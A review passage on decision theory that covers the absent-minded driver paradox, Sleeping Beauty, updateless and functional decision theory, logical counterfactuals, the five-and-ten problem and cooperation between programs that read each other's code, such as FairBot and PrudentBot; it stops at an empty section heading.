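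Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, blamed the way Piccione and Rubinstein had modeled the problem. He thought one information set should never contain two decision points on the same path. In his version, two agents are equally likely to reach the highway first, and each takes the other's behavior as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to drive on with probability 2/3. If they can behave differently, there is also an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always drives on. They then get 0 if the one who exits comes first and 4 if he comes second, for an average of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that the original driver can't achieve this. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, a 2025 paper on game trees, takes a milder view than Gilboa's. It treats the story as consistent with classical decision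 theory and distinguishes the story from Piccione and Rubinstein's model.

In another reply, *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), Battigalli gives an agent who reconsiders a little more control. The agent can change his present act and what he will do at decision points that his original plan would never reach. He can't change what he will do later at points the plan does reach, because once there he would have no sign that anything had changed. Battigalli proved that every optimal plan passes this test, and that every plan that passes it also passes Aumann and colleagues' test. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that this suits teams whose members can't communicate fully, but noted that an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to tell it whether to fire.

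Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that formal theory can't settle which account is right. But they did take a side on what the driver should do, writing in their original paper that commitment to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

### Halfers and thirders

The driver's belief that he is probably at the first exit came from counting arrivals. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a rule that gives each possible trip the probability it had in the bar, then divides that probability evenly among the exits the driver reaches on that trip. With p = 2/3, he takes the first exit on one trip in three and reaches both exits on the rest, so α is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

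Philosophers know this choice from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier awakening. "Thirders" count awakenings, as one might count the driver's arrivals, and say that when she wakes, the probability of heads is 1/3. "Halfers" say it is still 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. Dividing up the driver's whole trips is a halfer's method.

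Piccione and Rubinstein showed how to take money from someone who uses the halfer's method in a problem like this. At every awakening, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. She values it at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 and accepts. But on tails she accepts it twice, so she loses an average of 45 cents per experiment.

The thirder's probabilities can change without any new information. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, which he can't tell apart. Before the trip, he gives the car a 1/4 chance of passing both. When he reaches an exit, he gives it 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, although he already knew he would reach one. He should refuse to pay $30 at the start for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits, but he should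 buy one at every exit he reaches. Buying at the exits earns him $5 on average, because he buys two tickets if the car passes the first exit, when he can still win, and only one if it leaves there.

The beliefs that serve the driver well depend on what he thinks he is choosing. Suppose he is a thirder and thinks he is choosing p for both exits, with α changing to match. A reader of a LessWrong post on the problem calculated that the driver's expected payoff is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is largest at p ≈ 0.53. This value of p is too low because the calculation counts trips that include both exits twice, although each trip pays only once. A halfer avoids the double counting and gets 4p − 3p² again. The table gives the probability of driving on that each combination of beliefs and assumed choice supports, with its ex ante value.

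| What the driver takes himself to be choosing | With thirder beliefs | With halfer beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| his act at this exit only, as in CDT | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| his act at both exits, as in EDT | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

Two of the four combinations, CDT with thirding and EDT with halving, recover the best plan. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study general forms of both as alternatives to ranking plans ex ante. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses CDT with a compatible rule for beliefs in its algorithms for problems where an agent can reach the same information set twice.

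EDT has problems too. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) describes a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which a bookmaker can exploit followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders.

### Should the driver have become unsure at all?

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that people should sometimes keep a belief that their present evidence no longer supports. In one of his examples, a man builds a duplicate of his brain in a vat and switches it on one Friday. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as he does, so he can't tell from his present evidence which of the two he is. Schwarz thinks the man should still be as confident as he was on Monday that he is an ordinary person, because everything he has learned since then was what he expected.

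If he became unsure instead, he would be easy to exploit. In a version where he copies his whole body, he pays $0.90 on Monday for a ticket that pays $1 if he once went to school. On Saturday, no longer sure that he has a past, he sells it back for $0.60. He could also comfort himself about a worrying lump in his neck by having someone make a hundred copies of him in which the lump is harmless, because he would then think he was probably one of the copies.

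If the driver could keep his beliefs in this way, his conflict would disappear. In the bar, he knows that the next exit he comes to will be the first. If he were still sure of this when he got there, α would be 1, and the formula for the best p would give 2/3, as he planned. But he would then also know when he had reached the second exit, and he could drive home. The man with the duplicate brain can keep believing what he believed on Monday, but Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver can't.

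### Worse plans that pass the same test

The best plan always passes Aumann and colleagues' test if the agent can randomize, but other plans may pass it too. Suppose that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The driver's best plan is to drive on at both exits and get 2, but always exiting also passes the test. A driver with that plan knows that any exit he reaches is the first. If he drove on just this once, he would exit at the next one and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1.

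With these payoffs, a plan to drive on with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p². Driving on with probability 1/4 also passes the test, because the driver is then indifferent between driving on and exiting. This plan is worth 7/8, the minimum over all values of p.

Aumann and colleagues knew there could be several such equilibria. They held that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out. He must therefore still compare whole plans to find the best one, and his reasoning at the exit only confirms that he has no reason to deviate from that plan. Dai met the same difficulty in UDT 1.0, where an agent who changes one answer at a time can get stuck with $10 when $20 was available.

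Later game theorists developed both sides of the debate. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the modified multiself approach to games with several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. In Halpern and Pass's *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, players instead commit to their strategies before the game.

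### Dai's driver

Dai posted *The Absent-Minded Driver* on LessWrong in September 2009, about a month after he posted his updateless theory. The post cites Piccione and Rubinstein's paper and the reply by Aumann and colleagues. Dai writes the trip as a short program that calls S, the agent's algorithm, once for each exit, each time with a fresh random string. S calculates that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings. S never calculates the probability that it is at the first exit.

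Dai noted that in problems like this one, UDT is essentially what Aumann and colleagues called planning-optimality. He wondered why they had defended a more complicated test that bad plans can also pass, when they could have told the driver to remember the best plan, or work it out again, at each exit. He suggested that this simpler answer may have been too obvious to publish or seemed too alien for human beings. Aumann and colleagues also hadn't been thinking about an AI that can rewrite itself, or trying to solve many puzzles of this kind at once. In the comments, Dai conceded that UDT isn't very satisfying in one respect, because it gets the right answer without using the driver's beliefs about where he is.

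Piccione and Rubinstein had already endorsed keeping to the best plan, so Dai had little to add about what the driver should do. They had also suggested a reason for keeping to the plan that comes close to Dai's approach. In Savage's theory, the state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's act, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first. They wrote that one solution would be to stop maximizing expected utility based on current beliefs in such cases. They also agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that the right approach would stay mysterious until theorists had "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players". But they offered these ideas as possible directions for research and didn't build a decision theory on them.

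### From forgetful drivers to predictors

Jessica Taylor connected UDT to CDT more generally in her 2016 post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the agent chooses each act based only on his current observation and affects the world only through his acts. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for the thirder's rule. Taylor showed that an agent who follows CDT with thirder beliefs will be content to carry out any policy that UDT selects. The converse fails, as it does for the driver who always exits. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved much the same result in different terms in 1997.

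In their 2022 paper *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that a policy passes if and only if no slight shift toward an available act would raise its ex ante value to first order. The best policy meets this condition, but so does any other policy at which the value has zero slope, including the worst one in the altered driver problem.

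These results are about forgetful agents and exact copies, but they can also apply to a predictor who works by simulation. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a perfect simulation of the agent, and the agent thinks he is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If he is real, taking one box costs him $1,000. Even under CDT, one-boxing is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

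Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this approach extends. They also consider a predictor who is right 75 percent of the time. She might toss a coin and, if it lands heads, fill the box at random, or if it lands tails, simulate the agent. A thirder gives himself a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, so he calculates that one-boxing is better by about $332,667. On average there are 1.5 decisions, one by the real agent and half of one by a simulation. As with the driver, the thirder's figure is the ex ante figure, here a $499,000 advantage for one-boxing, divided by the expected number of decisions.

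But many predictors don't simulate anyone, and the link between an agent's policy and someone else's behavior can be complicated. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twins in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea chooses once, while Theodora chooses twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates.

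In one version, each of Theodora's choices is related to Dorothea's policy as if Theodora had run three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and done the opposite otherwise. If Dorothea is a thirder, she therefore gives herself only a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea. Three policies pass the test. Cooperating about 88 percent of the time earns her about 2.19, the most of any policy. Always defecting earns about 2.08. Cooperating about 36 percent of the time earns about 1.68, the least of any policy.

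The main results depend on how the other party's behavior, as a probability, varies with the agent's own probabilities of acting:

| How the other's behavior depends on the agent's policy | What Cooper and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| as if the other ran a fixed number of independent simulations | a thirder who counts the simulations as possible selves can follow CDT and keep to the best policy |
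| smoothly, so that it has a definite slope everywhere | a more general form of thirding, without literal simulations, supports the best policy in the same way |
| continuously, but perhaps with sharp corners | simulations can approximate the problem, and policies that pass in ever closer approximations can approach the best ones |
| with sudden jumps | in at least one problem, no reasonable beliefs about one's location support the best policy |

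Exact simulation is possible only if a polynomial with no negative coefficients describes the dependence. Suppose a twin cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p) when the agent cooperates with probability p. She is certain to cooperate if p is 1/2, and certain to defect if p is 0. A twin who relied on simulations couldn't do this. Even when p is 1/2, all her simulations might defect. Since they would also all defect if p were 0, she would have to respond by defecting, so she couldn't be certain to cooperate at 1/2. But 4p(1 − p) has a definite slope everywhere, so the more general form of thirding still works.

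That form gives more weight to possible selves whose behavior responds more strongly to the agent's policy. It also lets the agent's act change the probabilities of what they do, without requiring them to do exactly the same thing. Cooper and colleagues accept that the agent may therefore have to treat himself as possibly being someone who merely resembles him. If twins wear shoes of different colors, each can see which one she is, and a follower of CDT who takes that into account will defect.

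All of these results require the other parties to randomize independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that this condition can't be dropped. The results also use "best" in the evidential sense, so a policy gets credit for everything that varies with it, including a prediction based on the agent's genes.

For the case with sudden jumps, Cooper and colleagues count an agent's beliefs as reasonable if they meet two conditions. First, if he might have an exact copy, he must give some probability to being that copy and must think that each act he considers makes the copy more likely to do the same. Second, he must give no probability to being in a situation that his policy rules out. They construct a problem with a single best policy that an agent who follows CDT and has such beliefs will always want to abandon.

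## What does reasoning about one's own algorithm add?

An agent who thinks he may be the predictor's simulation can follow CDT and still take one box, but many predictors don't simulate anyone. FDT and UDT handle those predictors by having the agent suppose that his own algorithm had a different output, which is a logical counterfactual. If his algorithm returns "one-box", then "it returns two-box" is mathematically false, like an incorrect sum, but he still has to work out what would follow from it.

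### Why not suppose a different agent?

Gauthier, Fisher and Meacham avoid this difficulty. They compare how people with different dispositions or strategies would fare, and such people could easily exist. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't do something similar. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could have been true even if it is in fact false.

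Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent goes through a list of other decision functions, asks how well he would do with each, and imitates the best. They object that the predictor has analyzed the function the agent really uses, the one that goes through the list. If he imagines only that he had used a different function, her analysis stays the same, and her prediction no longer matches his choice. To restore the match, he must imagine that everyone who analyzes his real function finds that it behaves like the other one. Since it doesn't, he is again supposing a logical falsehood.

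The force of this objection depends on how the predictor got her information. If she copied the agent's program, then had he been a different kind of agent, she would have copied a different program, so Schwarz's supposition works. It is less clear that it works for twins whose identical programs have separate origins, because one twin could have been different without the other. Under FDT, the twins' choices still vary together.

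Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they need logical counterfactuals and consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be logically impossible. But they don't yet know whether it is false, whereas an agent may need to know what an option would have led to even when he can prove that he will reject it.

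### An agent that proves it should take less money

Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version of UDT. The agent has formal descriptions of its environment and its own algorithm, and a list of possible outcomes ranked from best to worst. Working down the list, it checks each policy for a proof that the outcome follows if its algorithm returns that policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. When the researcher with the computer virus has only the system's original code, the system can prove that refusing to pay leads to no attack, because her analysis of the code would also end in refusal. Nobody has to tell the system where copies of its algorithm are, since any valid proof takes them into account.

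The method's weakness is that it relies on the "if" of formal logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose that "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1, and that a program always returns "low". The method can prove that the program won't return "medium", so it can also prove that if the program returns "medium", the result is worth 3. It may then pick "medium" as the program's best policy.

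The method avoids this trap when it evaluates its own algorithm and can find every proof that exists. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, and would therefore choose that policy. This would contradict the first proof, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent.

Other proof-searching agents do worse. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which a program can take either $5 or $10. The program spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

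A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the program will find a proof that favors the $5, even though it seems that it never should. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The program will find the proof, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the $5.
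2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because its "if" clause is false.
3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. With enough time to search, the program's own formal system can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

The program's logic contains no error, and more computing time would not help. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, but only because the program doesn't take the $10. The right choice depends on what taking the $10 would have brought, which the statement doesn't show. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of such a statement a spurious proof.

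They admit that they rigged the example slightly, because the program takes the $10 by default and only a proof can make it take the $5. A program that considered the shortest proofs first, for either option, would take the $10. But if the environment were harder to predict, the shortest proof might be spurious.

Löb's theorem causes problems outside UDT too. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and philosophy become inconsistent when agents can form certain sentences about their own beliefs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), however, uses the theorem to show how programs that read each other's code can cooperate.

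### Does uncertainty help?

Real agents are rarely certain what they will do, so perhaps they can condition on each option instead of looking for proofs. But an unlikely act may be evidence of something irrelevant. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it conditions on going right, it concludes that it is malfunctioning and will probably do badly, so it goes left even if the right path is better.

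*Logical Induction* (2016) offers a more suitable kind of uncertainty. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. The probabilities work like prices in a market where programs bet on the statements, and no efficient program can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. An agent that uses this algorithm can be unsure of its own output because it hasn't finished computing it. The algorithm supplies part of what Dai assumed when he gave UDT a "mathematical intuition subroutine". But the probability it assigns to Fermat's last theorem being false, for example, falls to zero in the limit, and the paper does not guarantee that probabilities conditional on the theorem being false are reasonable.

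Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five-and-ten problem can recur in such a market. If one trader has most of the money and bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10, the agent trusts the market price and takes the $5. The market then cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Adding proofs would fix this simple case, but people want logical induction for problems in which the agent can't prove what each act leads to.

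One remedy is for the agent to occasionally choose at random, so that the trader sometimes has to pay up. The agent then learns that the $10 is better. But a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not predict a rare, random theft, which would then be profitable, but would reject an applicant with a settled willingness to steal. An agent that learned about stealing only from random trials would wrongly conclude that being willing to steal is profitable.

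In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski describes a troll who blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a random experiment, but not if it crosses deliberately. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only at random, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. Demski sketches how Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, so the agent stays off a bridge it could have crossed safely.

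### A graph that includes the decision rule

FDT relies instead on a graph of what depends on the agent's decision function. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) specifies such a graph by giving each ordinary variable a second node for the rule that determines it, so the agent's act and decision rule have separate nodes.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who wants to act as he would have bound himself to act must intervene on his decision rule instead of his act and stop conditioning on his observations. These two changes produce updateless CDT. Functional decision theory (FDT) also changes what the arrows in the causal graph mean. In a physical graph of the twin prisoner's dilemma, shared source code produces both twins' decision rules, so intervening on one rule does not change the other. In a logical graph,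 an arrow runs from one twin's rule to the other's, so the intervention changes both.

MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories, including a version of FDT that conditions on observations.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT with conditioning on observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
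| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT disagree only about the twins. They agree about the boxes because the graph treats the decision rule as a physical cause of the prediction, which it would not be if the predictor had used older code. Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in all three problems and doesn't need a logical graph. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only about cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

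A substitute is attractive because FDT has what MacDermott and colleagues call an "epistemic problem". One can in principle find out what an act causes by assigning acts at random to similar people and comparing the results. EDT requires only observing what similar people do and how they fare. But nobody can run a trial in which an algorithm gives an output that it doesn't actually give, so it is unclear how followers of FDT could learn what they need to know, even in principle.

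The graph would also have to cover many kinds of resemblance. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who runs the agent's algorithm in another programming language, one who matches the agent's choice 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and one who relies on an imperfect model of the agent. A method that recognized only identical code would miss all three.

Statisticians can sometimes infer causes from correlations, and an agent might hope to infer logical dependence in the same way. But *Operationalizing FDT* points out that a fact the agent already knows for certain can't be correlated with anything, so he would need some way to forget logical facts or return to a time before he knew them.

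### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

An updateless agent who learns how a coin landed can go back to his prior. Omega could instead use a distant digit of pi, with odd for heads and even for tails. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to him, as with the coin.

He then calculates the digit and finds that it is even. A prior that included every mathematical truth would have given "even" a probability of 1 from the start, so under that prior paying just loses $100. To justify paying, he has to be updateless about his calculations as well as his observations.

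Martín Soto, who discussed his work on this problem with Demski in the comments on Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, explains why the digit is harder to handle than the coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega can simulate the agent seeing tails without contradiction. But if the digit is odd and Omega tells the simulated agent that it is even, the agent may calculate the digit and catch the lie. Omega would have to falsify the calculation too, and Soto sees no principled way to identify which part of the agent's thinking is that calculation.

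The agent might have made a mistake and really be Omega's deluded simulation in a world where the digit is odd. If he assigns this probability e, paying has an expected value of e × $10,000 − (1 − e) × $100, which is positive only if e is above about 1 percent. For a calculation he can check several times, e should be far smaller.

Garrabrant doesn't think such problems are contrived. People who want to be able to keep a secret sometimes have to stay silent even when they have nothing to hide, so that their silence gives nothing away. The same applies when the secret is the result of a calculation.

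### When knowing more makes an agent worse off

In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, an agent facing Newcomb's boxes has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor reasons about the agent in general terms, while the agent can simulate the predictor's reasoning completely and find out whether box B is full. Once he knows, taking both boxes gains him $1,000 over taking only B. The predictor can foresee this, so she leaves B empty. His extra computing power puts him in the same position as the man who can see into the boxes.

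Slepnev devised a game with a similar moral, which Soares and Fallenstein describe. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. A woman who knows only that her UDT opponent is a very good predictor writes 9. The opponent simulates her, sees the 9, and writes 1.

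Demski's remedy is for the agent to think briefly, choose a policy using its beliefs at that stage, and then think for longer and follow that policy. This lets the agent settle on taking one box before it simulates the predictor. The agent also pays Omega if calculating the digit takes longer than the first stage. But Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to decide how long the first stage should be. If it is too short, the agent's beliefs are still unreliable, and if it is too long, the agent has already learned the digit.

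When an agent is uncertain about a coin toss, the natural prior is what it believed before the toss. An agent that has to compute before it can choose has no equally natural starting point. It can't evaluate a policy before it has calculated anything, but each calculation may reveal something it would have done better to ignore. Garrabrant notes that a logical inductor's beliefs don't consist of a Bayesian prior plus evidence, so the agent can't recover a prior by setting the evidence aside. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, but a realistic agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

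Attempts to get around this have had further problems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a construction that did not distinguish uncertainty about which logical theory holds from uncertainty about what computations return. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* proposes a plausible substitute for logical updatelessness, but it assumes an existing account of logical counterfactuals. *Operationalizing FDT* has the opposite problem, since its definition of logical dependence requires a way to forget logical facts.

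An agent could also be updateless about observations but not about calculations. It would pay Omega when the game depended on a coin and refuse when it depended on a digit it had already worked out. This is simpler, but it gives up the million dollars in the "agent simulates predictor" problem.

Researchers disagree about how much progress they have made. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. In 2023 Dai listed logical counterfactuals and logical updatelessness among the problems that nobody had definitively solved, and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. A researcher working on another mathematical theory of agents replied that recent progress supported the intuition behind UDT, but Dai still thought most of the problems were wide open. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and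 Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents following several versions of UDT would keep their way of making decisions over time.

### Schwarz's technical objections

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published some of his criticisms, including a complaint about missing citations. His main technical worry was that we have no good models of supposing something impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If FDT used that kind of supposition, the impossible supposition that it recommends two-boxing would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

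Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they never intended this kind of supposition. Their agent changes only what depends on the output of his decision function. That avoids the absurd conclusions but requires a rule for which consequences to draw and which to ignore. The five-and-ten problem shows what can happen without such a rule.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. After supposing that his function has a different output, the agent is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. His probabilities then break the ordinary rule that anything that follows from a certainty is also certain. The best reply in the FDT paper is that these hypothetical scenarios are like notes on scratch paper, not beliefs, so the agent's actual beliefs can stay coherent. But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that FDT satisfies the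 conditions of a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility from simpler principles. Schwarz points out that this theorem requires the probabilities to be coherent under the supposition too.

Finally, Schwarz asks whether supposing that FDT recommends a different act in one problem also changes what it recommends in others. If it does, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Ranking whole policies partly answers this question, because a policy specifies the agent's output for every input. But it doesn't settle what happens to other people's algorithms that resemble the agent's without being copies.

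### What philosophers had already worked on

Philosophers had been studying suppositions about the impossible for decades. On the best-known account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every counterfactual that supposes something impossible is trivially true. "If my algorithm returned two-box, I would be rich" and "if my algorithm returned two-box, I would be poor" would both be true, so the account can't help someone choose between boxes. Other philosophers have developed accounts in which some such counterfactuals are false, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite work on this going back to 1974.

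Work on uncertainty about mathematics also has a long history. Savage observed in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate it to comply fully with Savage's own theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Yudkowsky and Soares cite later proposals for reasoning under such uncertainty by Daniel Garber (1983) and Haim Gaifman (2004). *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) showed in a formal model that a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of their beliefs gains nothing from using counterfactuals to make predictions.

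Researchers around MIRI brought these subjects together by asking what an agent should suppose about the output of the computation it is using to decide. Hofstadter had run into this question but did not develop a theory. The five-and-ten problem makes the question precise, and one can prove that a reasonable-looking program facing it takes $5 instead of $10.

That states the problem more clearly but does not solve it. FDT gives definite answers in the standard puzzles because whoever describes the puzzle also says which predictions go with the agent's choice. Demski makes a similar point about decision problems in general. We can put different agents into a problem and see how each does, but an agent inside the problem can't do this with itself. He suspects that there is no single correct set of counterfactuals, because an agent's picture of its options changes at each stage of its thinking,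 and none of those pictures is uniquely right.

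## What do agents that can read each other's code add?

Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates with people he expects to cooperate. Suppose two constrained maximizers meet, and each will cooperate if and only if the other does. They follow this rule whether they both cooperate or both defect, so it doesn't settle what they do. *No Place to Hide* (1996) calls this Gauthier's coherence problem and examines two proposed solutions. According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier also never specified how people would come to have the constrained disposition.

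Anyone who writes such a player as a computer program has to specify how it finds out what the other player will do, and what it does if it can't find out. The obvious method is to run the other player's program and copy the result. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

### Programs that recognize themselves

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the economist Preston McAfee (in 1984) and Howard (in the 1988 paper that traced the symmetry argument to Rapoport) with a program that avoids the loop. The program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate without having to predict each other, because each only compares two texts, which is a finite task.

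In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson programmed moral players in the spirit of Gauthier's and entered them in a tournament against amoral ones. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (in which both players do worst if neither backs down). The moral players did better. Danielson also let players test and copy one another's principles. One of them, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only when this is necessary to get cooperation in return, so it exploits unconditional cooperators. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of the book, quotes Danielson's view that what best serves a player is "the manner in which he chooses these principles", rather than his acts or the principles themselves.

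The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard definition of program equilibrium in 2004. In his setup, people submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program receives the text of the others. The programs are in equilibrium if no one can gain by replacing only their own. With the payoffs used for Gauthier's players, two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves earn 2/3 each. Anyone who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1/3, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

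Tennenholtz proved that programs of this sort can support many other outcomes too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states his result as covering any outcome that players could produce by randomizing independently, as long as each gets at least what he could secure if the others tried to minimize his payoff. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates three times in four. They would average 1/2 and 3/4 respectively, and because both amounts exceed the 1/3 that each can secure, programs that punish any deviation can sustain the arrangement. Program equilibrium therefore doesn't determine which agreement people should reach, a question for which Gauthier had a separate theory of fairness.

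The exact-copy program is also fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. If two people had the same idea but wrote it differently, their programs would defect against each other.

### Cooperation by proof

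Mihaly Barasz, Yudkowsky and four colleagues wanted a program that responds to what another program does, however that program is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, they study FairBot, which uses a standard formal system for arithmetic to search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only truths, no other program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

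It is less obvious what two FairBots do against each other. Each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which also came up in the five-and-ten problem. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.

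1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable separately, so by step 1 both are true.
3. The formal system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then 'A and B' is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

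The argument works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages.

A similar argument doesn't show that both defect, because FairBot defects only when it has no proof of cooperation, not in response to a proof of defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses CupodBot, a program that defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and cooperates otherwise. Two CupodBots defect against each other. Both programs are reasonable translations of "cooperate if and only if he does", yet they lead to opposite results. The coherence problem therefore has a solution, but it depends on whether the program looks for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection, which Gauthier's rule doesn't specify.

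FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2/3 when it could have had 1 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same paper as FairBot, corrects this. It cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot and PrudentBot pass this test, but a program that always cooperates fails it.

PrudentBot has to look for this additional proof in a stronger formal system, which adds the axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. But if arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates. Arithmetic can't rule this out by itself, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

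On unconditional cooperators, FairBot agrees with Gauthier's constrained maximizer, and PrudentBot agrees with Danielson's reciprocal cooperator and FDT.

### Proofs of limited length

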